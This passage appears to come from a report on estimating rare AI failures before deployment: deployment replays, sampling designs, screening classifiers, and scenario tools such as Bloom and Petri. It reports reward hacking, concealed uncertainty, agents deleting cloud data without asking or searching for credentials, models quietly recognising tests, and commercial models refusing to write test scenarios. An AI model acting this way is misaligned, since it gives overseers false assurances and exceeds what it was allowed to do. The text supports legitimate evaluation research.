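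The timing of the forecasts also weakens the result slightly. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, just before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The March forecasts were not significantly better than either comparison. The April forecasts clearly beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.006). After seeing the real rates, the team found a mistake in the figures for the difficult prompts, and correcting it made the win much narrower (p = 0.047). They say the corrected result shouldn't count as confirmation.

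### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people's messages change from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Any difference from its real rates had to come from the environment or from chance. To measure the effect of changing messages, they compared GPT-5.4's replies in those replays with its replies to conversations from GPT-5.2.

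The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main problem was that its software for generating replies differed from the product's, which it has since fixed.

Changes in people's messages may be harder to deal with. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, although OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during those weeks. Using only the latest conversations would probably reduce the forecast error but would leave out seasonal tasks. An evaluator looking for rare tasks may therefore prefer a longer period, even if it makes forecasts for common behaviour slightly worse.

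OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports smaller errors from the environment. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much. Whether a developer completed the fifth step matters when judging its replays, because only that step compares a forecast with what happened.

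### Simulating an agent's tools

Agent sessions are harder to replay because an agent's next step can depend on files, websites and other systems that have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate each tool's responses.

They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model had access to the original session, past tool calls with their responses, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run commands in a copy of the code from the time of the session. A judge model then compared the real continuation of a session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none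 of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about the same as guessing.

That figure may somewhat overstate how realistic the simulator is, because the team had spent eight rounds improving it against its judge. In OpenAI's tests of its next two generations of models, the simulated version won about 42% of the time, so the simulation was still fairly realistic.

Some evidence also supports the forecasts for agents. In replays of internal coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company.

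OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's continuations as seriously misaligned or worse, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it flagged GPT-6 Astra more often for searching for passwords and other credentials, so a lower total can hide a rise in one kind of misbehaviour.

These results come from software, where a simulator can run many commands in a copy of the code and observe the results. A developer can't copy a chemistry laboratory in the same way. If an agent told a robot to draw up a reactive liquid with the wrong needle, the simulating model would have to predict the consequences from what it has learned about chemistry. If it made the same mistake as the agent, it might report a successful transfer. Replaying the chemist's task as robot work would therefore require a physical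 simulation or a specialist to check the commands.

### Whether models treat replays as tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Replays should reduce the problem because a real person wrote the user messages for a real purpose.

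Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the traditional tests in every group. The traditional tests were often recognizable from their format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests seem to have come from people trying out a model or asking for help with school assignments.

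They also checked the model's written reasoning for signs of awareness. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being graded or overseen in 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests. The rate in replayed conversations was within 2.6 times the rate in real ones.

Newer models and simulated tools may weaken this advantage. In the replay of coding tasks, OpenAI found signs that GPT-6 Astra suspected a test in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original sessions came from a mixture of models, so the last figure isn't directly comparable. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain the improvement. But OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning less revealing than that of earlier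 models, so it may sometimes suspect a test without saying so.

Tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, can trigger these suspicions, according to a comment on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Rare tasks might also trigger them, since an unusual and dangerous request resembles something a tester would write. An average of 5% across all conversations doesn't rule this out, because the model could treat all of the chemist's sessions as tests without visibly changing the average. Evaluators should therefore measure awareness separately for high-stakes rare tasks.

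### A public substitute for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators usually can't see a developer's conversations, but they can replay the public chats in WildChat. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of its conversations and replaced the final reply in each with one from a newer model. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When the WildChat forecasts were used to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would score 50%.

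Replaying WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 works surprisingly well. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often in these replays as in real use, although the models that originally answered those chats didn't have this habit. An outsider could therefore have found the problem without access to OpenAI's data.

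Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, though it helps a grader tell a deliberate falsehood from an honest mistake. Without the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 times to 3.1 times, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for one kind of misaligned behaviour, concealed uncertainty.

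WildChat is poorly suited to studying agents. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents' work than for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Such a collection probably contains little specialised work with tools.

A sample of 100,000 conversations is also too small for most rare tasks. A kind of misbehaviour has to occur about three times in 100,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing in the sample. If WildChat had the same mix of tasks as the deployment in the worked example, the sample would contain about one question like the chemist's. An outside evaluator would do better to search the whole collection of about a million conversations for relevant requests and replay all of them.

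### What replays can find among rare tasks

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It adds that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%.

The chemist's task falls well below this floor. Suppose the developer in the worked deployment replays one message from each of a million sessions, and the new model fails as often as the old one. The sample will contain about ten of the chemist's sessions and, on average, 0.2 serious failures. The chance of seeing at least one serious failure is 18%. Raising it to 95% would take about 15 million sessions, or a month and a half of all traffic.

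The high-stakes stratum as a whole is easier to measure. Its serious failures occur once in 100,000 sessions, so the same replay should contain about ten of them. If the graders had the specialist knowledge to recognise all ten, the developer could roughly estimate the stratum's failure rate, but couldn't tell which tasks were the most dangerous, because the ten failures would be spread over 100 tasks.

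Forecasts for all traffic can also hide a large change in one task. If a new model failed on the chemist's question one time in five instead of one in 50, it would produce 18 more serious failures a month. This would raise the overall rate by only 0.18 per 100,000 sessions, far less than the normal weekly variation in most of the behaviours that OpenAI tracks.

The graders in OpenAI's study probably wouldn't have counted the chemist's failure anyway. Their 20 kinds of misbehaviour include presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that it isn't, but not giving dangerous advice through an honest mistake. The audit for new kinds covered only misalignment, so it might not have flagged the mistake about needles either. OpenAI notes that a developer can use replays to measure other properties of a model. The developer would have to add graders to find accidents in specialist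 work.

Many specialist conversations never entered the chat samples. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, API customers, Codex, temporary chats, OpenAI employees, and users who hadn't allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons, and for GPT-5.6 OpenAI excluded conversations that included media such as images. A chemist's conversations would be missing from such a sample if she used her employer's account or attached a compound's safety sheet.

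Replaying more conversations can't make up for these exclusions. Suppose 80 of the chemist's 100 monthly sessions came through business accounts or the API. If the developer replayed every eligible session from that month, it would test the task only 20 times and have a 33% chance of seeing a serious failure. A developer that can't use business conversations could ask some business customers to run the replays themselves and report only the counts.

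When the conversations are available, a developer is much more likely to see a serious failure by searching for the rare task than by sampling at random. Replaying all 100 of the chemist's sessions, instead of a random sample of a million conversations, would raise the chance of seeing one from 18% to 87%. For rare failures, Williams and colleagues similarly suggest sampling risky conversations more often, then correcting for the resulting bias.

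Old conversations can't contain tasks that only a new ability makes possible, such as operating a laboratory robot. They may also lack later steps of familiar tasks, since a chemist who received a useless answer from the old model might never have asked the follow-up question about the needle. The forecasts stayed fairly accurate as people's messages changed between GPT-5 models, but Williams and colleagues warn that this isn't evidence about a sudden change in what a model can do. When a release makes new tasks possible, testers have to write cases for them or collect cases in a limited trial.

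## Deciding how many tests each kind of task gets

If the model fails seriously on one in 50 of the chemist's questions, an evaluator needs to test about 150 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure, because $1 - 0.98^{149} \approx 0.95$. An evaluator who samples sessions at random would have to grade about 15 million to include that many of the chemist's questions. At ten minutes per answer, a specialist would need 25 hours to grade 150 answers and 2.5 million hours to grade 15 million.

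Even so, running 150 tests for each of the deployment's 2,000 tasks would mean 300,000 tests, which would take 50,000 hours. Most evaluators can run far fewer, so they have to decide which tasks get them. Suppose the budget here is 20,000 tests.

### Five sampling designs

| Design | How the evaluator chooses tests | What it estimates well | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Gives every session the same chance | Common failures | No preparation, but a great many tests | The sample has almost no high-stakes sessions |
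| Stratified | Draws a set number from each stratum | An average over all sessions, such as expected harm | Sorting sessions into strata | Tasks that are rare within their stratum get few tests |
| Stratified with a minimum | Also gives every category at least a few tests | Failure rates of single tasks, as well as the average | Some tests that add little to the average | The minimum is too small to show anything |
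| Importance sampling | Draws likely failures more often, then weights the results to correct for it | The rate of rare failures | A way to predict where failures are likely | A few large weights dominate the result |
| Adaptive | Uses early results to decide where later tests go | An average when failure rates are unknown | Grading fast enough to guide the next tests | Early luck sends tests to the wrong place |

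### The allocation rule

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a simple rule for dividing the tests in stratified sampling in 1934. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) derive it in *TS-Neyman* by asking how much each additional test would help.

Let $W_h$ be stratum $h$'s share of sessions, $n_h$ its number of tests and $\sigma_h$ the standard deviation of its outcomes, which measures how much they vary. The evaluator multiplies each stratum's average result by its share and adds up the products. The variance of that estimate, which measures how far chance can move it, is

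$$V = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2\sigma_h^2}{n_h}$$

One more test in stratum $h$ reduces the variance by

$$\frac{W_h^2\sigma_h^2}{n_h(n_h+1)} \approx \left(\frac{W_h\sigma_h}{n_h}\right)^2$$

If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, the evaluator should move a test to the stratum where it helps more. Moving tests stops helping when $W_h\sigma_h/n_h$ is the same everywhere, so the best allocation is

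$$n_h \propto W_h\sigma_h$$

If a test can only pass or fail, the standard deviation of its result is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the failure rate. When failures are rare, this is close to $\sqrt{p}$, so a failure rate 100 times as high makes the standard deviation only ten times as large. Weighting failures by harm also multiplies the standard deviation by the harm weight.

In the worked deployment, the rule gives these allocations:

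| Stratum | Share of sessions | Standard deviation | Share × standard deviation | Tests for the failure rate | Harm weight | Product including harm weight | Tests for expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.95 | 0.0032 | 0.0030 | 65% | 1 | 0.0030 | 3% |
| Specialised | 0.049 | 0.032 | 0.0015 | 33% | 10 | 0.015 | 13% |
| High-stakes rare | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.0001 | 2% | 1,000 | 0.099 | 84% |

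Morikawa and colleagues show that when some tests cost more than others, the evaluator should divide each stratum's product by the square root of the cost of one of its tests. If a test costs $1 for common tasks, $4 for specialised ones and $25 for high-stakes ones, the high-stakes stratum's share of tests falls from 84% to 65%, but it still accounts for 94% of the spending.

### Why the goal comes first

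The next table shows how accurate each allocation would be with 20,000 tests. It gives the standard error, which is roughly the typical error caused by chance, as a percentage of the true value.

| Allocation | Common tests | Specialised tests | High-stakes tests | Standard error, failure rate | Standard error, expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19,000 | 980 | 20 | 85% | 213% |
| Equal | 6,667 | 6,667 | 6,667 | 60% | 12% |
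| Best for the failure rate | 12,914 | 6,658 | 428 | 48% | 46% |
| Best for expected harm | 509 | 2,625 | 16,866 | 199% | 8% |
| With a minimum for each task | 1,600 | 3,400 | 15,000 | 116% | 8% |

The best allocation for estimating expected harm is worse than random sampling for estimating the overall failure rate, because it leaves only 509 tests for the common tasks that make up 95% of sessions. Which allocation is better therefore depends on which of the two an evaluator wants to estimate. Equal allocation is a decent compromise, although its estimate of the overall failure rate has a standard error of 60%, so it is not very useful.

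The random sample is especially misleading about harm. It has an 82% chance of containing no high-stakes failure, and the estimate of harm will then typically be about 5% of the true figure. If it contains one, the estimate will be almost five times too high.

The allocation for expected harm also needs more high-stakes sessions than the 10,000 that occur in a month. The evaluator would have to either collect sessions for about seven weeks or write some of the cases.

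### A minimum for each task

An evaluator may also want to know which tasks are dangerous, and an average over all sessions can't show that. Morikawa and colleagues warn that optimising a single average can leave very few tests for small groups that matter for safety, and recommend a minimum number of tests for each stratum.

The same problem occurs within a stratum. The best allocation for expected harm gives the 100 high-stakes tasks an average of 169 tests each, but a task with five sessions a month would get about eight. If the model failed at that task one time in 50, it would probably pass all eight tests.

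The allocation in the last row of the table avoids this by giving 150 tests to each high-stakes task, two to each specialised task and eight to each common one. The evaluator then weights each task's results by its share of sessions. If tasks within a stratum are equally common, the standard error for expected harm rises only from 7.9% to 8.2%. In exchange, the evaluator has a 95% chance of catching any high-stakes task that fails one time in 50.

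Two tests per specialised task are enough only to catch very bad failures. They have a 75% chance of exposing a failure if the model fails the task half the time, but only a 0.2% chance if it fails one time in 1,000. Evaluators who report testing "every task" should therefore also give the smallest number of tests that any task received.

### When the guesses are wrong

The evaluator needs failure rates to calculate the allocation, but the tests are meant to measure those rates, so the evaluator has to start with a guess. The square root in the rule keeps the effect of a bad guess moderate. Suppose high-stakes tasks fail one time in 100, but the evaluator guesses one in 10,000. The high-stakes stratum then gets 35% of the tests instead of 84%, and the standard error for expected harm rises from 8% to 11%.

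Harm weights need more care than failure rates because the formula takes the square root of failure rates but not of weights. A tenfold error in a weight therefore shifts the tests as much as a hundredfold error in a failure rate. A wrong weight also changes the quantity being estimated, so running more tests can't correct the error. The evaluator should report results for each stratum so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own without rerunning any tests.

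A guess of zero is much worse than a low guess because the rule then gives the stratum no tests. This can easily happen when the guess comes from a small pilot. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, suggests querying a model a few times on each question and then dividing the remaining queries in proportion to the estimated standard deviations. If the evaluator applied that formula to strata after a pilot of ten tests each, the high-stakes stratum would have a 90% chance of showing no failures and therefore getting no further tests.

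A common remedy is to add a fraction of a failure to the pilot results. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) adds half a correct answer and half an incorrect one to each pilot, so ten tests with no failures give an estimated failure rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead sets a minimum for the estimated variance and for the number of tests per stratum.

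If all three pilots find no failures, the half-failure doesn't give the high-stakes stratum any extra tests. All three strata get the same standard deviation, so the allocation for the overall failure rate is proportional to their shares of sessions. The high-stakes stratum gets about 20 of the remaining tests, the same as in a random sample. Harm weights, which come from the evaluator's judgement rather than the pilot results, raise its share to 41%, and the standard error for expected harm is then about 11%.

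### Adaptive designs

An adaptive design updates the allocation as results arrive. The obvious method is to recalculate the standard deviations after each test and run the next test in the stratum where it seems most useful. But a stratum that looks safe after a few lucky tests may never be tested again, which would leave the mistake undetected.

Morikawa and colleagues propose TS-Neyman, a method that allows for the uncertainty in variances estimated from only a few tests. Before each test, it uses the results so far to draw a random but plausible variance for every stratum, then picks the stratum where a test would help most if those variances were true. A stratum with few tests has a wide range of plausible variances, so the method sometimes draws a high one and tests that stratum again.

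In a simulation with five strata whose error rates ran from 2% to 35%, each method was compared with an ideal allocation based on the true rates. The obvious method had up to 79 times the ideal allocation's mean squared error, using a pilot once to set the allocation had up to 38 times, equal allocation had at most 1.5 times, and TS-Neyman had about 1.1 times. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) also cites earlier work showing that a noisy pilot can make the estimated allocation worse than an equal one. An evaluator without good information about failure rates is therefore safer with equal allocation than with a formula based on a tiny pilot.

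Even TS-Neyman is little help when failures are too rare to show up in the tests. The lowest error rate in the simulation was 2%, which is 20 times the serious failure rate of the specialised tasks. The method also assumes that each result arrives before the next test begins, which is unrealistic if a chemist grades answers in weekly batches.

### The weights in importance sampling

In importance sampling, every result gets a weight to correct for how the evaluator chose it. The weight is the session's natural probability divided by its probability of being drawn for the test. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are those probabilities and $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

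$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,y_i$$

Suppose one session in 100 concerns reactive materials, and the evaluator draws 50 tests from those sessions and 50 from the rest. Reactive materials make up 1% of traffic but 50% of the tests, so each result from those sessions has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. Each result from the other sessions has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98.

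If five of the reactive-materials tests fail and all the others pass, the uncorrected failure rate is 5% and the corrected rate is 5 × 0.02/100, or 0.1%. If one of the other tests also failed, it would add 1.98/100 to the corrected rate, raising it to about 2.1%, or about 21 times as high.

The problem gets worse as the sample becomes more lopsided. If the evaluator drew 99 tests from reactive materials and only one from everything else, that one would have a weight of 99. If the model failed it, the estimated failure rate for all traffic would be at least 99%. The estimate is still right on average over many repetitions, but the evaluator normally runs the evaluation only once.

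Drawing some tests at random from ordinary traffic limits how large the weights can get. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach in simulated traffic. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of draws follows the natural probabilities, then $q(x)$ is at least $\varepsilon p(x)$, so no weight $p(x)/q(x)$ can exceed $1/\varepsilon$. For example, if half of the draws are natural, the largest possible weight is 2.

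That limit applies to each choice separately, and the weights multiply when a test involves several choices. Ten altered events in one simulated drive could give a weight as high as $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Testing an agent over many steps would raise the same problem, so it is safer to change how often each task appears than to change every message and tool response within a session.

### What accelerated vehicle testing achieved

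The best evidence that importance sampling can find rare failures comes from testing automated vehicles. Crashes are so uncommon that ordinary driving tests would need to cover hundreds of millions of miles. Researchers instead simulate traffic, make dangerous manoeuvres by other drivers more common, and weight the resulting crashes to correct for that change.

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied this to cars changing lanes in front of the vehicle. Feng and colleagues extended it to continuous highway driving with many other vehicles, using two simulated vehicles and tests of 400 metres each. The table shows how much testing each study needed for a set level of precision:

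| Test | Event | Ordinary simulation | Accelerated simulation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes | Conflict | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | About 2,800 times |
| Lane changes | Crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | About 11,700 times |
| Highway, vehicle I | Crash | 43.9 million tests | 87,400 tests | About 500 times |
| Highway, vehicle II | Crash | 141 million tests | 23,200 tests | About 6,000 times |

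For vehicle II, 4.6% of the accelerated tests ended in a crash, almost 300,000 times the rate in natural traffic. The weighted results still agreed with ordinary simulation, both overall and for each of five types of crash. Feng and colleagues changed only about 1.5% of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres, which kept the number of weights in each drive small.

The speedup tends to be larger for rarer events. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016), the method was about 100,000 times faster for crashes and injuries, but the speedup was 300 times smaller for conflicts, which are much more common.

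Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated city traffic. They estimated one crash every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The tests also exposed faults that nobody had listed, including unexpected stops at some roundabouts, which the developers then fixed. A vehicle that crashes this often would soon crash in ordinary simulation too, so the result is better evidence that the method finds faults than that it saves much time when testing a good vehicle.

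The companion paper on the method, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), combines these drives with fixed tests of basic skills. It cites a finding that over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Testers who test only strange situations would miss most of these crashes. This is a reason to keep some tests of a general model for common tasks, even when the goal is to estimate harm.

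Vehicle testers have two advantages over someone testing the chemist's task. They have data on how people drive, such as the database covering 34.9 million miles that Feng and colleagues drew on, and their simulator records crashes automatically. The 2026 simulation of human traffic produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in real crash data. There are no comparable data on how chemists ask about reactive liquids, and a specialist has to judge every answer.

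### Active testing of language models

Active testing applies similar ideas to language models. A surrogate model that takes little compute to run predicts which inputs the model under test will get wrong, and the evaluator collects labels (correct answers or expert grades) mainly for those inputs.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used importance weights on text-classification tasks and typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. The surrogate could be much smaller than the model it helped to test. The method did badly in one case because the dataset contained wrong labels. Of the 45 examples on which the tested model seemed most badly wrong, 75% were mislabelled. A few grading mistakes could make safety estimates similarly inaccurate if they fall on sessions with large weights.

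Berrada and colleagues also estimate the error from a single run by repeatedly resampling its weighted results. The resulting ranges contained the true error about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels. This check is useful for ordinary accuracy, but it can't reveal a failure missing from the sample. If all the tests pass, every resample passes too, so the estimated error is zero.

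Importance weights worked less well when models wrote out their answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found them no better than random sampling, because the surrogate was often confident about questions that were hard for the tested model. Those questions were unlikely to be selected and so had large weights. The researchers instead sorted questions into strata by how much the surrogate's ten answers disagreed in meaning, then used an approximate version of Neyman's rule. This method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy.

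These savings are much smaller than those for vehicles, mainly because wrong answers on benchmarks are common. In one comparison, even an allocation based on the true standard deviations reduced the squared error by only 17%. For expected harm in the worked deployment, the best allocation needs about 1/700 as many tests as random sampling, provided the evaluator can already identify the high-stakes sessions.

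Using disagreement between a surrogate's answers to predict serious failures is also risky. The radiology study by Wind and colleagues found that models often repeat the same dangerous answer and that many models make the same mistakes. If a surrogate confidently recommended the wrong needle every time, the chemist's question would count as easy and get few tests.

Another adaptive method moves towards severe behaviour in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. They drew 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 with the longest answers. They then varied those prompts and kept only the versions whose answers were at least as long as the shortest of the original 100 answers. Each round reached an event one-tenth as likely as the previous one.

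For Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, three such rounds produced a set of prompts in which 23.3% of answers reached 6,000 tokens. The estimated probability of an answer that long was therefore $0.1^3 \times 0.233$, or about one in 4,300. The procedure took 3,700 evaluations. A random sample of the same size would have had a 42% chance of containing no such answer.

The result depends heavily on the starting prompts. Eshra and colleagues used strings of word fragments generated with a small model, and using a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. They say the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method also needs a score that rises gradually as an answer gets worse. Length is easy to score this way, but for the chemist's task an evaluator might have to count missing safety steps, and an answer missing one step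 can be more dangerous than an answer missing four.

### Screening sessions with a cheap classifier

Every design except random sampling requires a way to find the relevant sessions. This usually means running a low-compute classifier over the traffic and passing the sessions it flags to a better grader.

Suppose a classifier screens the month's 10 million sessions for the chemist's task. It finds 90 of the 100 real sessions and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, or about 1,000. A specialist can manageably review the roughly 1,090 flagged sessions and discard the false alarms.

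The ten missed sessions are a bigger problem because nobody looks at them. If they are typical, the failure rate among the other 90 is a fair estimate. But a classifier may miss a session because the chemist never mentions that the liquid ignites in air, and the model may fail to warn the chemist for the same reason. If one of the month's two serious failures is among the missed sessions, the specialist will calculate a rate of one in 90 instead of one in 50.

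High-stakes sessions that a classifier misses can also get very large weights in the estimate. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of all high-stakes sessions and puts the other 1,000 in the specialised stratum. Those 1,000 sessions cause about ten serious failures a month, or nearly 10% of expected harm. With 2,625 tests for the specialised stratum, the sample will contain about five of the misplaced sessions and have about a 5% chance of including a failure among them. If the sample includes no such failure, the estimate of harm will typically be about 10% too low. If it includes one, that failure will count as about 187 failures, each with a harm weight of 1,000, and will add nearly twice the deployment's total expected harm to the estimate.

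If the classifier misses ten sessions among 10 million, random checks of unflagged sessions would rarely find any of them. It is better to write examples of the task in many different wordings, including some that don't name the danger, and count how many the classifier finds. The evaluator can also search the traffic by a second method and use the overlap to estimate the total. If the classifier finds 90 sessions, a keyword search finds 60 and 54 appear in both, the estimated total is 90 × 60/54, or 100. That estimate will be too low if both methods miss the same oddly worded requests.

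Cheap graders can also help decide where to use expensive ones. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a method in which a language model grades everything and people review a sample, reviewing less where the model's grades predict human grades well. This saves the most when the model grades some kinds of work reliably and others poorly. An evaluator could use a model to grade most of the common tasks and save the chemist's time for laboratory questions. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes a related method for dividing a budget between strong, costly raters and weak, cheap ones.

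### Lessons from usage-based software testing

Software engineers divided tests according to expected use long before language models existed. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes how to measure the way people will use a system and then allocate development and testing effort to match.

AT&T used this approach for Definity, a business telephone exchange. *A software reliability engineering success story. AT&T's Definity PBX* (Jensen, 1995) reports higher customer satisfaction, lower costs, and shorter development and testing times. AT&T made other changes over the same five years, including developing the product in smaller steps, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the testing.

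Allocating tests purely by use has the same weakness as random sampling, because an emergency function that hardly anyone uses would get almost no tests. *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* (Williams, 2014), a tutorial connected with Musa's courses, therefore recommends considering how critical each operation is as well as how often people use it. The harm weights in the worked deployment likewise account for how critical each task is.

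A reliability result also applies only to the pattern of use it was based on. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) shows how to adjust a worst-case bound when use changes, using how often each part of the program runs. A language model has no comparable parts, but an evaluator who kept the results for each stratum can reweight them by each stratum's new share of sessions. If high-stakes tasks grew from 0.1% to 0.2% of sessions in the worked example, the evaluator could calculate, without further testing, that expected harm would rise by about 95%. The calculation would be wrong if the growth came from new tasks with different failure rates.

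## Writing and grading tests for tasks few people know

An evaluator who wants 150 tests of the chemist's task will struggle to find them. Users bring the task to the model only about 100 times a month, and privacy rules may prevent evaluators from using those sessions. Few chemists know the liquid well enough to write the missing cases, and the same few are needed to grade the answers. Evaluators therefore usually combine several sources of test cases and leave much of the grading to a model. Each source affects the measured failure rate differently, and when failures are rare, a grader's mistakes can outnumber the real failures.

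### Where test cases come from

Experts are the best source of test cases for a task with no recorded sessions, because they know where beginners go wrong. A chemist who has worked with a liquid that ignites in air can write a case around each mistake. But the chemist will probably name the compound and mention that it ignites, and both details help the model notice the danger. A first-year student might only ask how to get the contents of a bottle into a flask. It helps if the expert decides what happens in the case and someone less experienced writes the user's message.

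Edited real sessions keep real users' wording and omissions. But the evaluator has to remove identifying details, and may also change quantities or compounds to make more test cases from a few sessions. Even small edits can greatly change how often a model fails. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a harmful request, without trying to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by a factor of 100 or more. They tested small open models, so the effect on an honest question to a leading model may be different. Where privacy rules allow it, the evaluator can run both the original and edited versions and compare the failure rates.

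Evaluators can build tests from incident reports and case records, which describe real situations. The evaluator rewrites the report as a request made shortly before the mistake and leaves out the outcome. However, people are more likely to report an accident than a near miss, and a writer who knows the outcome tends to include the details that turned out to matter. Medical case records have a similar problem because a doctor has already picked out the relevant symptoms, while a patient might mention the important one last. Famous accidents are probably in the training data, so a model may recall the lesson instead of working out the danger.

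A model can write hundreds of scenarios in an hour, varying the user's experience, equipment and wording. But if it doesn't know that the liquid attacks a certain kind of seal, it won't write a case about that seal, and the model under test may not know this either. Some models also refuse to write dangerous scenarios. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of AI products for schools. The team wrote cases about self-harm and abuse by hand, with help from an open model, because commercial models refused to generate realistic ones.

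Experts should check generated test cases for dangers that couldn't occur and for answers marked safe that aren't. Checking cases is faster than writing them, but an expert can easily overlook a danger that none of the cases mention. Experts should therefore list the likely mistakes before reading any of the cases.

The evaluator should report results separately for each source. Suppose a model fails on 2% of the edited sessions and 10% of the expert-written cases. A test set with equal numbers of both gives a failure rate of 6%, but a different mix would give a different rate. Only cases that represent real sessions can show how often the model fails in use. The others are mainly useful for finding out what can go wrong.

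### Bloom and Petri

Anthropic has released two tools that generate scenarios automatically. One of them, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures a single behaviour that the researcher specifies. A model first studies the description of the behaviour and writes scenarios that might bring it out. A model then plays the user and any tools while the model under test responds. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and Bloom reports the share that score at least 7.

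Petri is better suited to exploring what a model might do. Its auditor model starts from a seed, a short written instruction, and improvises a conversation that it can rewind to try another approach. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) recommends taking ideas for seeds from real incidents, safety research and discussions with colleagues, then reading the transcripts and revising the seeds. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a version developed with the UK AI Security Institute, includes more than 170 seeds.

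Gupta and colleagues validated Bloom by instructing models to behave in ten odd ways. They hid the instructions from Bloom and compared its scores for these models with its scores for the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten behaviours. It did not for the tenth, self-promotion, because the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one.

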